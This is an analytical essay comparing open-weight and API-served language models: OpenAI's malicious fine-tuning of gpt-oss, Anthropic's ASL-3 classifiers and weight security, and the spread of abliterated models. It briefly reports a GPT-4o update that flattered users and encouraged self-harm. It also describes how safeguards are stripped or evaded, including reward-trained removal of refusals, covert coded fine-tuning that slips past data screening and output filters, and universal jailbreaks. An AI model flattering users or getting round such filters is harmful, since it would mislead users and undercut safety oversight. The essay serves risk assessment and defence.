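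Their method needs precise outputs for freely chosen numerical inputs, so adding noise to the outputs defeats it. It can't be used directly on a commercial language model, which accepts only sequences of tokens and often returns only sampled text.

Some networks also have weights that no query can reveal. If one unit is always off whenever an earlier unit is on, a small change to the weight between them doesn't change any output. Rolnick and Körding show that such networks aren't rare coincidences. In an extreme case, the lockpicking model with the shut gate, the hundred storage weights could have any values without changing any answer.

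Even where a network can be reconstructed from its outputs, the method can't recover the scale of the weights, which Rosati and colleagues found affects how fast a model relearns. Someone who used it would therefore have a working copy but wouldn't know how quickly fine-tuning would change the original.

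## Releasing the weights or serving the model: gpt-oss and Claude Opus 4

A developer can publish a model's weights, or keep them on its own servers and sell access to the outputs. In May 2025, Anthropic began serving Claude Opus 4 behind filters meant to block help with weapons, and added protection against theft of the weights. In August, OpenAI released the weights of gpt-oss, after trying to find out how dangerous someone could make them.

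### Training gpt-oss to be dangerous

Developers of earlier open models had estimated the risk of misuse by measuring how often the model refused harmful requests. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) point out that this tests only the model as released, which an attacker can change. Their team at OpenAI therefore trained the larger of the two gpt-oss models to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity, which they call malicious fine-tuning, and then measured its capabilities. They kept the altered weights private.

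They first removed the refusals with reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to produce answers that earn high scores. They gave high scores for complying with unsafe requests. The refusal rate fell to nearly zero without much loss of ability.

For biology, they then trained the model to browse the web while reasoning, on a mix of public and internal datasets that included the WMDP questions. The model was weakest at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, so they had o3, an OpenAI model available only as a service, insert errors into real protocols, and trained gpt-oss to find them. For cybersecurity, they used 264 "capture the flag" challenges, in which the player breaks into a practice system to retrieve a hidden string.

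OpenAI compared the biology model with a version of o3 that didn't refuse, as a stand-in for what an attacker could get from o3 by jailbreaking it. It also compared the biology model with three open models: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking.

| Biology test | Fine-tuned gpt-oss against o3 | Against the open models |
|---|---|---|
| Written answers on the stages of making a biological threat | Worse | No clear difference |
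| Multiple-choice questions on practical know-how | One point better | Level with Kimi K2 |
| Finding errors in published protocols | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek |
| Troubleshooting unpublished protocols | Worse | Clearly better than all three |

SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, helped run four further tests. On average, the fine-tuned model did about as well as o3 and three to five points better than DeepSeek R1 with a browser.

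The cybersecurity training achieved little. Any gain on professional-level challenges was within the margin of error, and every version of gpt-oss scored below o3. In five simulated networks, where an attacker has to chain many steps, every model scored zero without hints. The original model had never refused these tasks, so the training had no refusals to remove. It mostly failed for general reasons, such as mismanaging time limits and giving up on promising approaches. Wallace and colleagues estimate that the model would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional set. That many attempts may be feasible for someone searching public code for flaws, but would probably deter someone trying to stay unnoticed on a live system.

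### Capability instead of refusals

The first row of the table shows why OpenAI couldn't rely on refusals. The released model scored zero on the written questions because it declined to answer them. After malicious fine-tuning, it scored above the human experts' baseline of 20%. The claim that the model doesn't answer such questions would have been reassuring and true of the released model, but false of a model that others could make from the same weights.

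OpenAI instead argues that the most dangerous version its researchers could make was no more capable overall than o3, which was below the level that OpenAI calls "High". In biology, a High model gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that an internal safety group reviewed the tests and agreed that the model did not reach High. It adds that on most of the biology tests, some other open model already scored at or near gpt-oss's level.

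This is a claim about W, the greatest harm that a given class of attackers can reach from the weights. Developers of tamper-resistant training try to lower W, while OpenAI measured it and argued that it was already low enough. (OpenAI had also roughly halved several biology datasets before training, but this had no visible effect on the scores.)

The first step of the argument is better supported than the second. METR (2025), an evaluation group that reviewed the method, notes that o3 had already beaten the expert baseline on three of four biology tests. The exception was finding errors in protocols, so the judgement that these models were below High depended heavily on their weakness at this one task. OpenAI told METR that it had internal thresholds for High in biology, but didn't share them. Outsiders can therefore see that gpt-oss is roughly as capable as o3, but can't check OpenAI's reasons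 for considering that level acceptable.

METR made 17 recommendations, and OpenAI says it adopted nine. METR considered six of the 17 urgent and found that OpenAI had at least partly addressed all six. METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve its text. METR says this didn't change its conclusions, though it removed one reference to an earlier draft.

Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with other open models but didn't give those models the same malicious fine-tuning. They therefore probably underestimated what an attacker could already do with the other models and overestimated what gpt-oss would add, which makes the comparison more cautious.

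### Attackers' budgets and later methods

Wallace and colleagues assume an attacker who has machine-learning expertise, good training software, the ability to collect specialised data, and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but who can't train a model like gpt-oss from scratch. This attacker is far stronger than those in most tests of tamper resistance, some of which involve only a few hundred training steps.

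Even so, the team measured only a lower limit on W. They list several things that might make an attack stronger, including larger and more varied training data, more elaborate software around the model, and further pre-training on the biology documents that OpenAI had filtered out. They tried a few alternatives for cybersecurity, and none added more than four percentage points. But someone in 2028 will still be able to apply that year's methods to the weights OpenAI published in 2025, and no test before release can include those methods.

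For open models, the relevant budget is arguably that of the richest group likely to publish its retrained weights, because an attacker could download those weights without spending anything on training. METR notes that OpenAI's threat model excluded better-resourced groups of this kind, such as a biology start-up that retrains the model extensively for its own purposes and then publishes the new weights.

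OpenAI can't correct a mistake in gpt-oss by withdrawing the model. Casper and colleagues contrast gpt-oss with an update to GPT-4o, a model OpenAI served itself. In April 2025, after outsiders found that the update flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, OpenAI went back to the previous version. People were downloading gpt-oss-120b more than three million times a month, and nobody can recall those copies.

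Wallace and colleagues also warn against relying only on comparisons with existing open models, and recommend considering the absolute level of risk too. If each new release scores two points higher than the last on a hazard test, ten releases add 20 points, even though every developer could truthfully say that its own model made little difference. Wallace and colleagues expect that even small open models may eventually reach High, and hope that methods such as TAR will help by then. That looks optimistic given how quickly other researchers broke TAR.

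### Filters and security for Claude Opus 4

Anthropic couldn't make the same argument for Claude Opus 4. In a trial described in the system card, people who used the model to draft plans for acquiring a biological weapon scored about 2.5 times as high as people who had only the internet. In *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), Anthropic said it hadn't established that the model had crossed the company's danger threshold, but could no longer rule this out. As a precaution, it applied the ASL-3 safeguards that its policy requires for models above the threshold.

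ASL-3 has a deployment standard and a security standard. The deployment standard is meant to prevent the model from giving extended help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, especially through universal jailbreaks, which are single methods that get a model to answer most of the questions it should refuse. The main safeguard is a set of classifiers, separate models that read what the user sends and what Claude produces, and block the exchange if it looks dangerous. The security standard is meant to stop people from stealing the weights.

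The deployment standard works only while the security standard holds, because a thief could run the stolen model without the classifiers and remove its refusals as easily as those of an open model. Anthropic's claim therefore allows the model to be dangerously capable only if everyone outside the company is limited to sending queries. OpenAI's claim about gpt-oss is meant to hold for people who have the weights, as long as the model isn't too capable.

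### How well the classifiers work

Anthropic had published tests of the classifiers a few months earlier. For *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Sharma, Tong and colleagues wrote a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content, had a language model generate examples of each in many styles and languages, and trained the classifiers on the examples. The output classifier scores an answer as the model writes it and can stop the answer partway through.

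Anthropic offered up to $15,000 to anyone who could use one jailbreak to get full answers to ten forbidden questions from a prototype protected by classifiers. About 180 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours trying, and none succeeded, but the prototype blocked too many harmless requests to be usable. Anthropic then built a less restrictive version and tested it on 10,000 computer-generated jailbreak prompts, which succeeded 86% of the time without the classifiers and 4.4% with them. The new version raised the refusal rate on ordinary traffic by only 0.38 percentage points, but needed about 24% more computation.

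In February 2025, Anthropic invited the public to attack this version. Of 339 participants, four got through all eight levels, one of them with a universal jailbreak. So the classifiers make an attack much harder but not impossible. A 4.4% success rate also isn't negligible for someone who can try many times. But a provider can notice a user who keeps sending blocked requests and close the account, which the developer of an open model can't do.

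These tests used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which predates Opus 4. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham et al., 2026) describes a second generation of classifiers that Anthropic developed for its later models. The new system judges each answer together with the conversation that led to it, because attackers had found ways to make harmful answers look harmless out of context. It also uses linear probes on the model's activations, which take little extra computation. The system refused 0.05% of ordinary traffic, and the team reported strong protection against universal jailbreaks after 1,700 hours of attacks.

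The most recent claim comes from Anthropic's *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), which compares Claude with GLM-5.3, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai. It found that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, depending on the test, while the same attacks never succeeded against the safeguarded Claude models it tried. This is good evidence of a large difference between the models, though Anthropic was testing its own product, and the failure of simple attacks is only weak evidence about how the best attacks would do. Claude's safeguards have not stopped all worrying use. In October 2026, CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* mentioned a revelation from the previous month that people had used Claude in ways that could support work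 on biological weapons.

Anthropic also restricts who can query some models. Claude Mythos Preview was the first model Anthropic considered able to build sophisticated cyberattacks on its own, and in spring 2026 the company offered it only to selected organisations that defend important software.

### Protecting the weights from theft

Anthropic says its ASL-3 security consists of more than 100 measures. For example, two people must approve access to the weights, and the company limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold them. Because the files are large, the limit gives the company time to notice a theft. A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, and copying it at one megabyte per second would take 23 days.

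The standard covers criminal groups, hacktivists and corporate spies, among others. It doesn't cover state programmes that target Anthropic specifically, and shortly before Opus 4's launch the company revised its policy to exclude sophisticated insiders as well. The classifier results therefore give no assurance about what a determined government could do with Claude. Anthropic doesn't claim that they do, but a reader who sees only those results could easily miss this.

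Security also has to last. With an illustrative 2% chance of theft each year, the chance over five years would be almost 10%. However, a stolen model becomes less valuable as others catch up, and open models are catching up quickly. The UK's AI Security Institute found in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that two recent open models were about as good at cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months before them. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months.

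GLM-5.3 shows how short the delay can be. *Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) reports the results of Anthropic's main test, in which models tried to build a complete attack on a known flaw in Chrome's JavaScript engine. GLM-5.3 succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts, and Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced five months earlier, succeeded in 56. In the meantime, according to Fasano and colleagues, defenders with access to Mythos Preview had found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. Keeping the weights private gave them a head start of only a few months.

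### Fine-tuning through a provider

A provider can also let customers fine-tune a model without handing over the weights. In 2023, Qi, Zeng and colleagues removed most of the refusals from GPT-3.5 Turbo in this way, using ten training examples and less than 20 cents' worth of OpenAI's service. They describe this in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!*

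The provider can screen the training examples, but Halawi, Wei and colleagues (2024) found a way around this in *Covert Malicious Finetuning*. They first used harmless text to teach GPT-4 a code, then trained it on harmful requests and answers written in that code. A person or program checking the examples would see nothing recognisably harmful. The resulting model followed coded harmful instructions 99% of the time and replied in code, so filters on its inputs and outputs missed the harmful content too.

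Unlike a developer of open models, the provider can still test each customer's fine-tuned model before serving it, record how people use it, and delete it if something goes wrong. But a claim about the original model's outputs doesn't carry over to a fine-tuned version, so the provider has to test each version again.

A model can also contribute to harm without producing anything that a filter ought to block. Research from 2026 found that fine-tuning an open model on a guarded model's harmless answers can make the open model better at harmful tasks.

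### Open releases in late 2026

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on August 14 but delayed releasing the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen the safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking as U.S. AI* (2026). Until the release, only selected security partners had access. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts this temporary restriction with OpenAI's and Anthropic's practice of requiring organisations to register for their most capable cybersecurity models.

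Strengthening those safeguards had only a brief effect. *AI安全擔憂之際 Abliteration反其道推「不說不」模型* (商傳媒, 2026) reports that by August 31, a start-up called Abliteration had launched a version of GLM-5.3 without its refusals. The start-up markets it for offensive cybersecurity and for testing other systems. Any refusal rate that Z.ai and its partners measured during the two weeks no longer applied to every version in circulation.

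Government testing of open models has often come after release, when it can inform people but can't stop the release. CAISI, the US government's testing centre, judged GLM-5.2's safeguards and security "mixed" three weeks after the model's weights came out (*Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2*, 2026). It published its assessment of the next model, GLM-5.3, and its cyber abilities on September 17. In August, the US government had introduced a voluntary scheme for safety checks before release, but 商傳媒 reports that the scheme doesn't cover open models.

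The French company Mistral also released its model in stages. It offered Large 4, which has a trillion weights, through its own service on October 6 and published the weights at the end of the month. Casper and colleagues recommend staged release because a developer can watch how people use a model while it can still change its plan. Mistral presents the model's skill in cybersecurity as a reason to use it. A high score on a cybersecurity test is a reason for a defender to use a model, but in an argument like OpenAI's it would be a reason against release.

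Amazon followed on December 1 with Ergo. The results that Amazon (2026) puts first in its announcement concern programming, office tasks and science.

| Test | Ergo | Kimi K3.1 Pro | GLM-5.3 | Mistral Large 4 | Claude Opus 5.5 (closed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE (programming) | 74.2 | 77.9 | 69.5 | 59.1 | 71.3 |
| AutomationBench-AA (office automation) | 70.0 | 73.3 | 62.2 | 57.8 | 69.5 |
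| Terminal-Bench Science | 21.3 | 35.7 | 5.7 | 3.1 | 61.2 |
| Amazon's own programming tasks | 65.4 | 58.6 | 44.3 | 39.4 | 85.3 |

Open models now match a leading closed model on some of these tests and are far behind on others. The scores don't measure how dangerous someone could make any of these models. To show that, a developer would have to publish the results of a serious attempt at malicious fine-tuning, as OpenAI did for gpt-oss.

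The comparison with existing models has also become easier to pass. OpenAI compared gpt-oss with Kimi K2 and DeepSeek R1, but a developer today can compare its model with Kimi K3.1 and GLM-5.3. A new open model can therefore be much more dangerous than gpt-oss while adding little to what people can already download. This is the gradual escalation that Wallace and colleagues warned about.

### Models with their refusals removed

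The most common way of removing refusals is "abliteration", which deletes the refusal direction from a model's weights. WYSU (2026), a public radio station, reported in May that Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open models, listed over 6,000 abliterated models, up from about 600 in 2024. In July, Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, counted more than 6,500, including models with similar labels such as "uncensored". By November, these models included versions of GLM-5.3, and one developer was advertising an unrestricted version of Kimi K3.1.

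Vonk reports that removing GLM-5.3's safeguards costs about $1,200. Stokel-Walker reports that the altered model complied with every harmful request in one set of Anthropic's tests. The developer of another altered version says it still refuses 7.5% of harmful requests. The Combating Terrorism Center describes a pilot benchmark in which abliterated models had almost no guardrails left.

These counts are a poor measure of how much harm the models could do. Many of the models may be small, and removing a model's refusals doesn't teach it anything new. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who wrote a popular tool for removing refusals, told Stokel-Walker that it "turns a model into an answering machine". By the reasoning OpenAI used for gpt-oss, 6,000 altered versions of a weak model matter less than one version of GLM-5.3.

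The altered models do make attacks more convenient. Alan Woodward, a security researcher at the University of Surrey, told Stokel-Walker that determined criminals could remove the safeguards themselves, but that distributing altered models to everyone is a different matter. Hugging Face forbids models designed to gain unauthorised access or generate malicious code. In October it removed a version of GLM-5.3 whose name included "for offensive cyber", but left up similar models from the same developer. Andy Arditi, whose research on the refusal direction led to abliteration, says he feels "a bit torn" about such models.

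### The case for open weights

Much of what researchers know about the difference between weights and outputs comes from open models. Researchers could show that unlearned knowledge returns after fine-tuning, or that a single direction controls refusals, only because they could change the models' weights and inspect their internals. Casper and colleagues mention DeepSeek R1, whose release let independent researchers study the safety of a model close to the leading ones. A closed developer could give researchers similar access, but it would choose who got access and which questions they could study.

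Open weights also make users less dependent on the developer. Nolan (2026) reports that Mistral is marketing Large 4 to businesses worried about losing access to closed AI (*Mistral says its new model, Large 4, is the best open model*). Zingg and colleagues note that nobody can withdraw a model from a user who has the weights and enough computing power. Such a user can also check that the file hasn't changed, whereas a customer of a closed service has to trust that the provider is serving the model it advertised and that updates won't change the model's behaviour. A hospital that tests a downloaded model in January, for example, can confirm in June that it is still running the same weights.

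*Media Monitor* (2026), summarising an article in MIT Technology Review, also gives a political argument for open models. It cites Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute, who thinks the clearest reason for them is to prevent extreme concentrations of power. The article also describes large commercial interests on both sides. Nvidia's chief executive wants more American open models, while Anthropic, which called GLM-5.3 a major risk in a report, sells access to closed ones.

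In cybersecurity, the argument for open weights is that defenders benefit too. They can run an open model on their own machines, without sending sensitive code to another company and without a filter that misclassifies their work as an attack. Fasano and colleagues accept that GLM-5.3's abilities can help defenders, but think its weak safeguards significantly increase what malicious users can do.

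Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, replied that nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to GLM-5.3 by October 6 (Blanco, 2026, *GLM-5.3*). Lambert considers this evidence against calls to ban open models, but it is fairly weak because the weights had been public for less than six weeks and investigators often can't tell which model an attacker used.

A writer in Lawfare thinks the question is already settled in practice. The writer says governments should prepare for a world in which everyone can run a model as capable as Anthropic's Mythos 5 at home, and should put more effort into securing their own systems than into guardrails and export bans. This may be right for cybersecurity, where a defender can use the same model to find and fix a flaw before an attacker exploits it. The argument is weaker for biological weapons, because protecting people against a new pathogen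 takes much longer than patching software.

Defenders of open weights also compare them to open-source software, where many people can look for flaws and fix them. Zingg and colleagues think the comparison fails when it comes to fixing flaws. A programmer who finds a bug can usually correct a few lines of code, but nobody has an equally simple and robust way to correct a language model.
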